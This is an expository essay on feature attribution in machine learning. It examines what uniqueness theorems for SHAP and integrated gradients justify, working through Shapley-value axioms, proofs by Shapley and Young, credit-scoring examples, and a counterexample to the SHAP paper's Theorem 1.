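# Deriving Explanation Methods from Axioms: What a Uniqueness Theorem Does and Does Not Justify

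## Background: attributions, cooperative games and axioms

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes a set of features as input (for example, the pixels of an image, or an applicant's income, age and debts) and returns a number, such as a probability or a credit score. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that measures how much each feature contributed to the output on one input. A feature's number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

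A neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees contains nothing that corresponds directly to "the contribution of income", so somebody has to define it. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions, and two of the best known are SHAP and integrated gradients. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), borrows a formula from game theory. Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), adds up the model's gradients (its rates of change) along a straight line between a reference input and the actual one.

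Both teams defend their method by listing properties that a good attribution should have and citing a theorem that exactly one method of a certain kind has all of them. These properties are called axioms, which here means requirements rather than self-evident truths.

### Why methods give different numbers

The choice of method matters in practice because the methods often conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The team then compared six methods on four datasets. One test used a neural network and COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants by seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for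 multiple defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other.

Much of this conflict arises because the methods measure different quantities, each of them correctly. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) simulates data in which the outcome is a sum of four terms plus noise. One of the terms is a feature $X_2$, whose average value is 2. Suppose the network has learned the sum perfectly and $X_2$ equals 2 in the case being explained. The plain gradient for $X_2$ is 1, because the output rises by one unit for each unit of $X_2$. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives 2, which is what $X_2$ adds compared with a case where it is zero. A method that compares the case with the average case gives 0, because this $X_2$ is exactly average.

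The last two numbers differ only in their *baseline*, the reference input against which a method compares the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution needs a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. For image models, they suggest an all-black image. They also show how using the gradient alone can fail, with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method assigns $x$ an attribution of zero, although only $x$ could have moved the output from 0 to 1.

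The attribution depends, however, on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the function $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. With baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature ½. With baseline $(1,0)$, it gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, since only the second differs from the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports the same kind of shift for a network applied to the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable test case from the study of chaos. Two baselines produce two different maps of feature importance, and the paper comments that "neither picture is wrong".

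### Cooperative games and the Shapley value

The formula behind SHAP comes from the problem of how to divide something that several people earn together. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) gives the standard set-up, which starts with a finite set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$. Any group of players $S$ is a coalition, and a function $v$ assigns to each coalition a number $v(S)$, the amount its members can secure on their own, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ for the empty coalition. The players and the function $v$ form a cooperative game. Game theorists call $v$ the characteristic function, but researchers who work on explaining models usually call it the *value function*.

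In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the total. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) explains the rule by imagining players who arrive one at a time, with every order equally likely. Each player receives the average amount that their arrival adds to the worth of those already present. One of Shapley's examples has a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own only their labour. Suppose there are two peasants, and one working alone brings in a crop worth 60 while both together bring in 90. A landlord who arrives first adds nothing, because nobody is there to work. A landlord who arrives second adds 60, and one who arrives third adds 90. The landlord's Shapley value is the average of these three amounts, 50, and the peasants get 20 each.

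Written out for any game, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The difference in parentheses is the *marginal contribution* of $i$ to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, because there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange those who come before and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those who come after. So the formula is the random-arrival average, with orders that place the same coalition before $i$ grouped together.

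To apply this to a model, treat the features as players and the output as the thing they produce. What remains is to specify what the model "earns" when only some features are present. A model normally needs a value for every feature, so an absent feature has to be represented somehow. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a simple rule: features in $S$ keep their actual values, and all others take their baseline values. In symbols, with input $x$ and baseline $x'$,

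$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}) - f(x').$$

Subtracting the constant $f(x')$ gives the empty coalition a value of zero and leaves every marginal contribution unchanged. Other rules for $v$ are possible, such as the one in SHAP's original definition, which averages the model's output over inputs that share the known feature values. A different rule defines a different game, usually with different Shapley values.

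### A worked example

Consider a toy credit-scoring model with two yes-or-no features. Let $a = 1$ if the applicant has a steady job and $b = 1$ if the applicant has savings, and let the score be

$$f(a,b) = 10a + 20b + 20ab.$$

The last term is an interaction that adds 20 only when both features are present. The applicant has a job and savings, so $a = b = 1$ and the score is 50. The baseline is $a = b = 0$, with a score of 0. The four coalitions are worth $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(a) = 10$, $v(b) = 20$ and $v(ab) = 50$.

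Two features can arrive in only two orders:

| Order | Added by a | Added by b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 10 | 40 |
| b, then a | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The Shapley values are 20 for the job and 30 for the savings. In each order, the feature added second gets the whole bonus, so averaging over the two orders splits it evenly.

The attribution loses information because it has only two numbers, while the model has three coefficients. Treated as a model, the attribution is the formula $20a + 30b$. This formula gives the right score for an applicant with both features (50) and for one with neither (0), but it gives 20 instead of 10 for a job alone and 30 instead of 20 for savings alone. Lundberg and Lee call such a formula an explanation model, and the methods that produce one *additive feature attribution methods*. Sundararajan and Najmi describe attributions as "a kind of forced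 linearization of the function".

### The four standard axioms

*Completeness* requires the attributions to add up to the whole difference between the output and the baseline output:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) = f(x) - f(x').$$

In the example, $20 + 30 = 50$. Game theorists call this axiom efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.

*Dummy* requires that a feature get an attribution of zero if it never changes the value of a coalition it joins. Formally, if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$. Neither feature in the example is a dummy, so we add a third input, $c$, that has no effect on the score. In each of the six possible orders of arrival, $c$ adds zero, and the averages for the other two features remain 20 and 30.

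*Symmetry* requires $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$ whenever features $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable, meaning that $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ containing neither. A job alone is worth 10 and savings alone are worth 20, so these two features are not interchangeable and may receive different attributions. They are interchangeable in the bonus term $20ab$ taken by itself, where the Shapley value gives 10 to each.

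*Linearity* concerns several games at once. For any two games $v$ and $w$ on the same players and any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$\phi_i(\alpha v + \beta w) = \alpha\,\phi_i(v) + \beta\,\phi_i(w).$$

The score is a sum of three simpler models. The Shapley values for $10a$ are $(10, 0)$, those for $20b$ are $(0, 20)$, and those for $20ab$ are $(10, 10)$. They add up to $(20, 30)$, the same answer as before.

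Some sources count three axioms and others count four. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original list, which has three axioms because its version of completeness already covers dummy players.

### What a uniqueness theorem asserts

A single axiom does little to narrow the choice of attributions. Completeness requires only that the two attributions in the credit example total 50, and $(25, 25)$, $(50, 0)$ and $(70, -20)$ all do. Even three of the four axioms do not determine a unique rule, since each rule in the following table satisfies all but one.

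| Rule | a | b | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 20 | 30 | none |
| Divide the total equally | 25 | 25 | dummy |
| Use a single fixed order, a first | 10 | 40 | symmetry |
| Divide in proportion to what each feature is worth alone | 16.7 | 33.3 | linearity |
| Credit each feature with the drop when it alone returns to baseline | 30 | 40 | completeness |

Equal division gives a third of the score to the useless input $c$. The fixed order gives the entire bonus to $b$, although $a$ and $b$ have the same role in it. The proportional rule is undefined when the solo amounts sum to zero, so in those games we can split the score evenly among the features that are not dummies. The rule then gives $(10, 20)$ for $10a + 20b$ and $(10, 10)$ for $20ab$. These sum to $(20, 30)$, but the rule gives $(16.7, 33.3)$ for the full score. The last rule counts the bonus twice, so its attributions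 sum to 70.

A uniqueness theorem, or characterization, states that exactly one method satisfies every axiom on a list. This combines two claims. The first is existence, that at least one method satisfies all the axioms. Existence can fail: if the axioms included completeness and also required each attribution to equal the drop in the last row of the table, no method could satisfy them, since 70 would have to equal 50. The second claim is uniqueness proper, that no more than one method satisfies all the axioms.

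Both claims hold only within limits that the theorem has to state, one of which is the class of methods considered. Serrano's statement of Shapley's theorem covers only rules that return exactly one list of payoffs for each game, which excludes rules that return a range of acceptable divisions. Lundberg and Lee's version covers additive feature attribution methods. Sundararajan and colleagues claim uniqueness for integrated gradients only among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, and they note that averaging over several paths admits other methods.

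The other limit is the class of functions on which the axioms must hold. Shapley's theorem covers every game with a finite set of players in which each coalition's worth is a single number that its members can divide freely. Uniqueness depends heavily on this breadth. If the class contained only the credit example, dummy and symmetry would not apply, and linearity would have no second game to relate to the first. Only completeness would constrain the attributions, and every split of 50 would satisfy it. The axioms single out $(20, 30)$ for this applicant because the same method must also satisfy them on other models, including one whose score consists only of the bonus.

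## The argument from uniqueness, premise by premise

A uniqueness theorem proves that exactly one method has certain properties. Concluding that you should use that method on your credit model requires further assumptions about evidence, explanations and the people who will read the numbers. A defence of SHAP or integrated gradients that rests entirely on its theorem needs all five assumptions below, which neither method's paper lists in one place.

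1. Experiments cannot settle which explanation method is right.
2. Each axiom states a property that every good explanation should have.
3. Exactly one method satisfies all the axioms.
4. The object that the theorem speaks of is the model we want explained.
5. A method that satisfies the axioms is fit for the uses to which people put explanations.

From these it follows that anyone who wants an explanation should use the method that the theorem singles out.

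Premise 3 is the only one a mathematician can check with a proof. The others can fail even when the mathematics is correct, as the credit-scoring example shows. Its Shapley values were 20 for the job and 30 for the savings. Premise 2 holds only if, among other things, the two numbers had to sum to 50. Premise 4 holds only if the four coalition values represent the model. A missing job meant $a = 0$, so the example treated "nobody knows whether the applicant has a job" and "the applicant has no job" as the same thing. Averaging over all applicants would distinguish the two, and the theorem would apply equally to the resulting numbers. As for premise 5, a loan officer who reads "steady job: 20" may infer that losing the job would lower the applicant's score by 20 points. The score would fall by 30, because the applicant would also lose the bonus for having both.

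The wording of the SHAP paper reflects premise 4. Lundberg and Lee state that their result holds "for a given simplified input mapping", which specifies what the model receives when features are missing. Premise 5 appears in their introduction, where they write that correctly interpreting a model's output creates appropriate trust, shows how to improve the model and helps people understand the process behind the data. Their theorem does not connect its three properties to any of these benefits.

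### The case against experiments

The best-known defence of premise 1 comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who considered testing an attribution method for images by randomly varying the intensities of the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how far the network's score falls. A good method should find the pixels that matter, so the fall should be large. But the altered image may look unnatural, and the score may fall only because the network wasn't trained on images like it. They were less worried about this for linear and logistic models, which are too simple to produce strange outputs when a feature is removed.

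The other test uses images in which people have drawn a box around the object, and measures how much of the attribution lies inside the box. This assumes that the network relies on the object rather than its surroundings. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf. The network may well have used the leaf, since surroundings help to identify an animal. If it did, the test penalises a correct attribution.

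A bad result in such tests can therefore come from the altered data, a faulty model or a faulty attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that "every empirical evaluation technique we could think of" failed to distinguish these causes, so they turned to axioms.

This is a report of an unsuccessful search, and it applies to tests in which nobody knows what the network computes. Researchers can avoid the problem by building a model whose workings they know in advance, as in later experiments. But Sarpong and Commey note in their July 2026 survey that evaluations on the same benchmarks still lead to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful to the model.

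Premise 1 also has a deeper justification that doesn't depend on unnatural images. In the credit example we know the whole formula, yet no experiment could decide whether the job's contribution is 10, 20 or 30. All three are correct, because a job adds 10 without savings and 30 with savings, and 20 is the average. We still have to decide which of these quantities the word "contribution" should refer to. If this is why experiments cannot settle the matter, then the axioms record a decision about what to measure rather than finding a right answer that experiments missed.

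Neither ground exempts premise 5 from testing. Researchers can test whether loan officers predict a model's behaviour better with attributions than without them, and they can do so before agreeing on what "contribution" means. Lundberg and Lee supplemented their theorem with user studies and reported that SHAP values matched human intuition better than the output of several existing methods. The full-strength version of premise 1 comes from the integrated gradients paper, and people who defend SHAP by its theorem alone accept less evidence than Lundberg and Lee offered.

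### The appeal of "unique"

The abstract of the SHAP paper claims "a unique solution in this class with a set of desirable properties", and the section containing the theorem is titled "Simple Properties Uniquely Determine Additive Feature Attributions". Wording like this makes it look as if a method's inventors discovered it rather than chose it.

LIME, an earlier method, explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers chose heuristically how to weight the copies, measure the misfit and penalise complexity. They then derive the particular choices that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, so what had been a designer's judgment now looks like a consequence of a theorem. They say that methods that return other numbers "violate" local accuracy or consistency, which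 makes a difference between methods sound like an offence. (Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not decrease when the model changes in a way that decreases none of that feature's marginal contributions.) Somebody still had to select the properties and the input mapping, but that judgment is now among the theorem's assumptions, where fewer readers will look for it.

Uniqueness also carries some of the authority of economics. The SHAP documentation describes the software as "a game theoretic approach" that connects "optimal credit allocation" with explanations of single predictions. Shapley proved that his value is the only rule with certain properties, which does not by itself make it optimal. His theorem does not identify any quantity that the Shapley value maximises. Game theorists have also proposed many other rules for dividing a total. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), a paper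 on cooperative games in machine learning, stresses the wide range of alternatives.

Textbooks repeat the claim as well. *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls the Shapley value "the only explanation method with a solid theory" and objects that no theory explains why LIME should work. Molnar also lists many limitations. For example, a positive Shapley value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction, and LIME may be the better choice for laypeople, who prefer explanations with few features. Molnar therefore gives the theory a lot of weight but does not treat it as decisive. Earlier editions are credited with a stronger suggestion, that Shapley values might be the only legally compliant method where the law demands explanations, but it does not appear in the current online text.

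A vendor can cite a theorem without running a test, because the theorem holds for every dataset. AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values* tells users of SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, that no other measure of a feature's importance has the same "desirable properties" as the Shapley value. The page spells out only one of these properties, completeness, so a customer cannot see what makes the method unique. AWS's *SageMaker Clarify explainability with SageMaker AI Autopilot* recommends SHAP for audits and regulatory requirements, building trust, supporting human decisions and debugging. These recommendations all fall under premise 5, and the fact that the attributions add up correctly gives that premise little support.

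Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* is more careful about premise 4. It warns users, the people most likely to overlook this premise, that an attribution shows a feature's effect only relative to the baseline, and that another baseline may significantly change both the numbers and their interpretation.

Claims of uniqueness also tend to become stronger when other writers repeat them. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents integrated gradients as the only method that satisfies certain desirable axioms, and describes two, sensitivity and implementation invariance. But Sundararajan and colleagues had written that their method "certainly isn't the unique method" to satisfy those two. The survey also leaves out the restriction to single-path methods.

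### Stronger and weaker readings

On the strong reading of a uniqueness theorem, all five premises hold, so everyone should adopt the method. People who doubt some of the premises can still use the axioms for a more modest purpose.

Researchers can use axioms to rule out attribution methods. Sundararajan and colleagues did this before proposing a method of their own. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this test, as do deconvolutional networks and guided back-propagation, two methods for tracing an output back through a network. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate this axiom. Both pass the output back through the network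 layer by layer, using ratios of finite changes instead of derivatives. The chain rule ensures that derivatives give the same result whatever the intermediate steps, but it does not hold in general for those ratios, so the attribution can depend on how the network is implemented.

Rejecting DeepLIFT for this reason requires accepting only one axiom. The rejection doesn't depend on uniqueness, and it supports integrated gradients only insofar as that method satisfies the same axiom. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) separates these points when it attributes the method's "theoretical allure" to three claims: that integrated gradients satisfies the axioms, that other methods fail at least one of them, and that only path methods can satisfy them all. Someone could accept the second claim and still doubt that the list of axioms is complete or that the third claim is true.

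Another option is to treat the axioms as a definition of the thing measured. Molnar's chapter comes close to this when it describes the four Shapley axioms as together "a definition of a fair payout". This makes the theorem useful, because it guarantees that exactly one thing fits the definition. The statement "the job contributed 20 points" is then true by definition, but this doesn't settle whether anyone deciding on a loan should care about that number rather than the 30 points the applicant would lose by losing the job. The definition makes premise 2 unnecessary, since nobody has to show that a stipulated meaning is the right one, but it gives no support to premise 5.

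The least demanding use of the axioms is to compare methods. Researchers record which methods satisfy which axioms, and they need not believe that every axiom describes a desirable property.

| Use of the axioms | Premises it needs | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Compare methods | none | stating which properties each method has |
| Filter out methods | 2, for one axiom | rejecting a method that breaks this axiom |
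| Define a quantity | 3 and 4 | reporting a number with an exact meaning |
| Strong reading | 1 to 5 | adopting the method |

### What economists use characterizations for

The economist William Thomson has written extensively about how to do axiomatic work. Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, offers a user's guide that covers common mistakes in formulating axioms and urges readers to see each study as part of a larger programme. One of its lessons, as Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) summarise it in *What's in an axiom?*, is that the properties people consider important should drive the study, rather than the wish for a neat characterization of a particular rule. Thomson (2023), in *Characterizations and Impossibilities*, argued against the common view that the main aim is to characterize particular solutions. He sees the aim as understanding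 what axioms imply in various combinations and where they have to be traded off against each other.

Problems of conflicting claims show why this matters. Suppose a bankrupt firm owes one creditor 100 and another 200, and only 150 is left. Paying in proportion to the claims gives them 50 and 100, paying equal amounts gives them 75 each, and imposing equal losses gives them 25 and 125. Each rule expresses an intelligible idea of fairness, and an economist can look for axioms that lead to it. A judge told only that one of the rules was "the unique rule satisfying certain desirable properties" would learn very little without knowing which properties go with which division.

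In an interview with Chun and Chambers (*William Thomson*, 2021), the economist William Thomson described working out the consequences of value judgments as value-free science. An economist can leave the judgments themselves to others, such as a bankruptcy judge or citizens at large. The strong reading lacks this division of labour, because the people who prove the theorem also supply premise 2. Endriss and Schmidtlein similarly argue that mathematics cannot determine which properties are reasonable to require of a voting rule, and that even the standard axioms of their field may not be acceptable to everyone or in every circumstance.

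Thomson also proposes testing an axiom by asking whether "the man on the street" would understand the idea behind it and endorse it, at least in some circumstances. Dummy would probably pass. Linearity is a harder case because it concerns weighted sums of models, which the person on the street will never see. Thomson does allow axioms that mainly help make an otherwise intractable problem manageable, in the hope that later work can do without these "crutches". That is a sensible research strategy, but an axiom accepted on those terms cannot support premise 2.

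Thomson adds that the method works best when a few numbers describe the whole problem. A claims problem with ten claimants takes eleven numbers, the ten claims and the amount to divide, and everybody has an opinion about it. A cooperative game with ten players takes 1,023 numbers, one for each non-empty coalition, and few people have firm intuitions about how to divide the total. Thomson also wants people to try economists' rules in practice, because theorists may worry about things that hardly matter to users and dismiss things that matter a great deal. So Thomson, whose field gives the argument from uniqueness its prestige, would not replace tests with axioms.

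There is also a logical reason for caution. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?*, ask how theorems that are "no more than equivalence results" can help economists who want to predict behaviour. They are discussing theories of individual decision-making, and they propose several uses, but the description also fits uniqueness theorems for attribution methods. If exactly one method satisfies the axioms, accepting all the axioms is equivalent to accepting the method, so a reason to doubt the method is also a reason to doubt at least one axiom. Someone who finds that Shapley values mislead loan officers has learned that at least one of the axioms is a poor requirement for that purpose.

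The same consideration applies when several theorems characterize one method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) derives integrated gradients from four different sets of axioms. In Thomson's terms, this is valuable because it shows users more of what they commit themselves to when they choose the method. But the results are not four independent arguments for integrated gradients, since the method was held fixed while the axioms varied.

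### Modelling decisions and the choice of axioms

Sarpong and Commey give three reasons for organising their survey around axioms. First, axiomatic results are general. Integrated gradients provably satisfies completeness, so this holds on every benchmark. Second, axioms show why methods disagree. When two methods explain the same prediction differently, Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which is correct is usually ill-posed and amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They write that stating the axioms openly "converts an unresolvable empirical dispute into a modeling decision". Third, axioms show when methods that look different are the same. Exact Shapley values, KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP values by regression) and certain weighted linear regressions compute the same quantity, and one version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients as the steps between inputs become small.

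The point about equivalence is the most secure of the three. An analyst who runs both KernelSHAP and an exact Shapley calculation and sees them agree has only checked the arithmetic. Generality is less clearly an advantage, because we can't use a property that holds on every benchmark to tell which tasks the attributions will help with.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) question the whole approach in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook that grew out of a course at the University of Tübingen. They accept that Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy both completeness and strong monotonicity (which the SHAP paper calls consistency), and they paraphrase the result as a conditional: "If we want these nice properties, we must use SHAP." But they know of no strong argument that attribution needs these properties, and they find none in the SHAP paper. They observe that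 papers of this type usually start from different axioms and conclude that only their own method satisfies them all. "Everything depends on how we choose these axioms", they write, and they regard none of the axioms as absolutely necessary.

Sarpong and Commey agree with Mucsányi and colleagues that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report those assumptions along with the results. Neither work supports the strong reading. For Sarpong and Commey, stating the axioms turns the dispute into a modelling decision, which is progress because people can see what they disagree about. Mucsányi and colleagues still want to know what would make one decision better than another, and they see axioms as one possible link between a real-world need and a method. The textbook's position is stronger on this point, because modelling decisions can be good or bad for a given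 purpose, and evidence about the purpose can show which.

A function from the integrated gradients paper illustrates the difficulty. It outputs the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Both inputs are 0 at the baseline, and $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ in the case to be explained, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline and only changes in the smaller input affect the output. The Shapley value assigns ½ to each input, because neither can raise the minimum while the other stays at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these answers. Each method has its own uniqueness claim, and both claims could be correct, since they concern different axioms and different classes of methods. Premise 3 would then hold for both methods,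 and choosing between their answers would require an argument about what the explanation is for.

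## Shapley's uniqueness theorem and its use in SHAP

Premise 3, that exactly one method satisfies all the axioms, is true of the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley proved this in 1953 for completeness, dummy, symmetry and additivity (linearity without the weights). The SHAP paper relies on a different version of the theorem, which leaves out symmetry and is false without it.

### Shapley's proof

The proof breaks a game into *unanimity games*, which are simple enough that the axioms determine how to divide each one's value among the players. For a group of players $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all of $T$ and 0 to every other coalition.

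First, every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. To find the weights, start with single players and work upwards. A single player's weight is what that player earns alone. The weight of a larger group is what remains of its worth after we subtract the weights of all the smaller groups inside it:

$$d(T) = v(T) - \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subsetneq T} d(R).$$

The weight $d(T)$ is the bonus (or loss, if negative) that appears only when all members of $T$ work together. If we move the sum to the other side, $v(T)$ equals the total weight of all the groups inside $T$, including $T$ itself. The weighted sum of unanimity games assigns $T$ the same value, so $v = \sum_T d(T)\,u_T$.

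In a two-player game with $v(1) = v(2) = 1$ and $v(12) = 3$, the weights are 1 for each player alone and $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$ for the pair, so $v = u_1 + u_2 + u_{12}$. The credit score $10a + 20b + 20ab$ already has this form, with weights 10, 20 and 20.

Second, three of the axioms determine how to divide each piece. In the game $d(T)\,u_T$, a player outside $T$ never changes what a coalition earns, so the dummy axiom gives that player zero. Any two members of $T$ are interchangeable, because a coalition that lacks both still earns nothing after one of them joins. Symmetry therefore gives all members of $T$ the same amount, and completeness makes the amounts add up to $d(T)$, so each member must get $d(T)/|T|$. In the example, each player gets 1 from their own piece and ½ from the joint piece.

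Third, additivity requires the division of the whole game to be the sum of the divisions of its pieces:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}.$$

Each player gets $1 + ½ = 1.5$. Since the same steps work for every game, at most one rule can satisfy all four axioms.

The random-arrival average satisfies the axioms, so such a rule exists. In any order, the players' contributions add up to $v(N)$, because each contribution is the difference between one running total and the next. A dummy adds nothing in any order. For two interchangeable players, we can pair each order with the one in which they trade places, and what one player adds in the first order is what the other adds in the second. A player's contribution in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's contributions in each.

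This proof needs additivity to connect the pieces to the original game, because the other three axioms only determine how each piece is divided. Anyone who doubts that attributions should add up across models therefore has a reason to look for another proof.

### Young's theorem

In 1985, H. Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry and *strong monotonicity*. Under strong monotonicity, if player $i$ adds at least as much to every coalition in game $v$ as in game $w$, then the player's payoff must be at least as high in $v$, i.e. $\phi_i(v) \geq \phi_i(w)$.

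If a player's marginal contributions are the same in both games, the inequality holds in both directions, so the two payoffs must be equal. A player's payoff can therefore depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. The dummy axiom follows from this, because a dummy adds zero to every coalition, as does every player in a game where all coalitions are worth zero. Completeness and symmetry give every player zero in that game, so a dummy must get zero in every game.

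The credit example shows how Young's argument works without additivity. If the score is just the bonus, $20ab$, symmetry and completeness give 10 to the job and 10 to the savings. If the score becomes $20b + 20ab$, the job still adds nothing alone and 20 when the applicant has savings, so its attribution stays at 10. The score is now 40, so completeness gives the other 30 to the savings. Restoring the term $10a$ doesn't change what the savings add, so they keep their 30, and the job gets the remaining 20 of the 50 points. The general proof builds up a game in much the same way, one unanimity game at a time.

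We used symmetry only at the start, to split the bonus equally. If we had given the whole bonus to the savings, the same reasoning would have led to 10 for the job and 40 for the savings. Completeness and strong monotonicity both allow that result.

Some characterizations do not assume symmetry. Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution*, cite a theorem by Casajus that uses completeness, dummy and an axiom called differential marginality. Under this last axiom, if the difference between two players' contributions is the same in two games, the difference between their payoffs must also be the same in both. Symmetry follows from comparing a game that has two interchangeable players with the game in which every coalition is worth zero. The two players contribute equally in each game, and dummy gives them both zero in the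 second, so their payoffs must be equal in the first. Symmetry is redundant in this theorem because differential marginality compares two players with each other, whereas strong monotonicity only compares a player with the same player in another game.

Hiraki and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem for an alternative to the Shapley value. They start from two rules, one that gives each feature its value alone and one that gives each feature the drop in output when only that feature is removed. Both rules then divide the remainder, positive or negative, equally among the features. The average of the two rules equals the Shapley value for up to three features but generally differs from it for four or more. Hiraki and colleagues adjust this average so that dummy features get zero, and characterize the result by completeness, dummy, a weaker form of differential marginality, a condition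 on simple benchmark games, and axioms that limit how many coalitions the rule may use.

The two simple rules are attractive in practice because they are faster to compute. With 20 features, they require the model's output for 42 coalitions, while an exact Shapley calculation requires it for more than a million. The theorem also means that premise 3 holds for a rival of SHAP, so a defender of SHAP has to argue that Shapley's axioms are better.

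### Theorem 1 of the SHAP paper

Lundberg and Lee state their theorem for additive feature attribution methods. They describe the input with a list $x'$ of ones and zeros, in which $x'_i = 1$ means that feature $i$ is present and $x'_i = 0$ that it is missing. Let $f_x(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, however one chooses to represent the absent ones. The theorem uses three properties:

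- *Local accuracy*: the attributions of the present features, plus the output $\phi_0$ with no features present, add up to $f(x)$.
- *Missingness*: if $x'_i = 0$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- *Consistency*: if two models $f$ and $f'$ satisfy $f'_x(S) - f'_x(S \setminus \{i\}) \geq f_x(S) - f_x(S \setminus \{i\})$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(f', x) \geq \phi_i(f, x)$.

According to Theorem 1, exactly one additive feature attribution method has all three properties, and it assigns each feature its Shapley value.

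Local accuracy is completeness, and consistency is strong monotonicity. Missingness is easy to confuse with dummy, but it requires much less. It requires zero attribution only for features absent from the input, whereas dummy requires it for present features that the model ignores. If the applicant's file is complete, missingness has no effect, and Theorem 1 amounts to Young's theorem without symmetry.

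Lundberg and Lee knew that they were dropping an axiom. They cite Young, write that the dropped axiom is "redundant in this setting", and argue for this in the paper's supplement.

### A fixed order also has the three properties

A counterexample to the theorem is the rule that uses one fixed order of the features for every model and credits each feature with what it adds to those before it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a University of Amsterdam bachelor thesis supervised by Tim van Erven, applies this rule to the game with $v(1) = v(2) = 1$ and $v(12) = 3$.

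If feature 2 always comes first, it adds 1 and feature 1 then raises the total from 1 to 3, so the attributions are 2 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. They add up to 3, as local accuracy requires. Missingness holds because the rule gives absent features zero. Consistency holds because each attribution is one of the feature's marginal contributions, so it can't fall if none of them does. But the Shapley values are both 1.5. Two different methods therefore have all three properties, so Theorem 1 is false as stated.

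Sundararajan and Najmi had already published a counterexample of this kind in an appendix in 2020. Their model multiplies three features, $x_1x_2x_3$. Each feature is independently 1 with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise 0, and an absent feature takes a random value from this distribution. In the case to be explained, all three features equal 1. Adding them in the order 1, 2, 3 raises the expected output from $\varepsilon^3$ to $\varepsilon^2$, $\varepsilon$ and then 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the third feature gets 0.99, the second about 0.01 and the first about 0.0001. The Shapley value gives each feature about a third.

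There are sometimes good reasons to treat orders differently, though a fixed order may look contrived. Aaron Fisher's note *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* shows that a method keeps the properties in Theorem 1 under any weighting of the orders, as long as the weights are non-negative, add up to one and stay the same for all models. In Fisher's hypothetical example, an analyst estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19 from three findings: no cough, a fever and a positive nasal swab. The fever raises the estimate from 10% to 20% if the analyst learns of it first, but only from 96% to 99% if the analyst learns of it right after the swab. The fever's contribution averaged over all six orders is about 7 percentage points.

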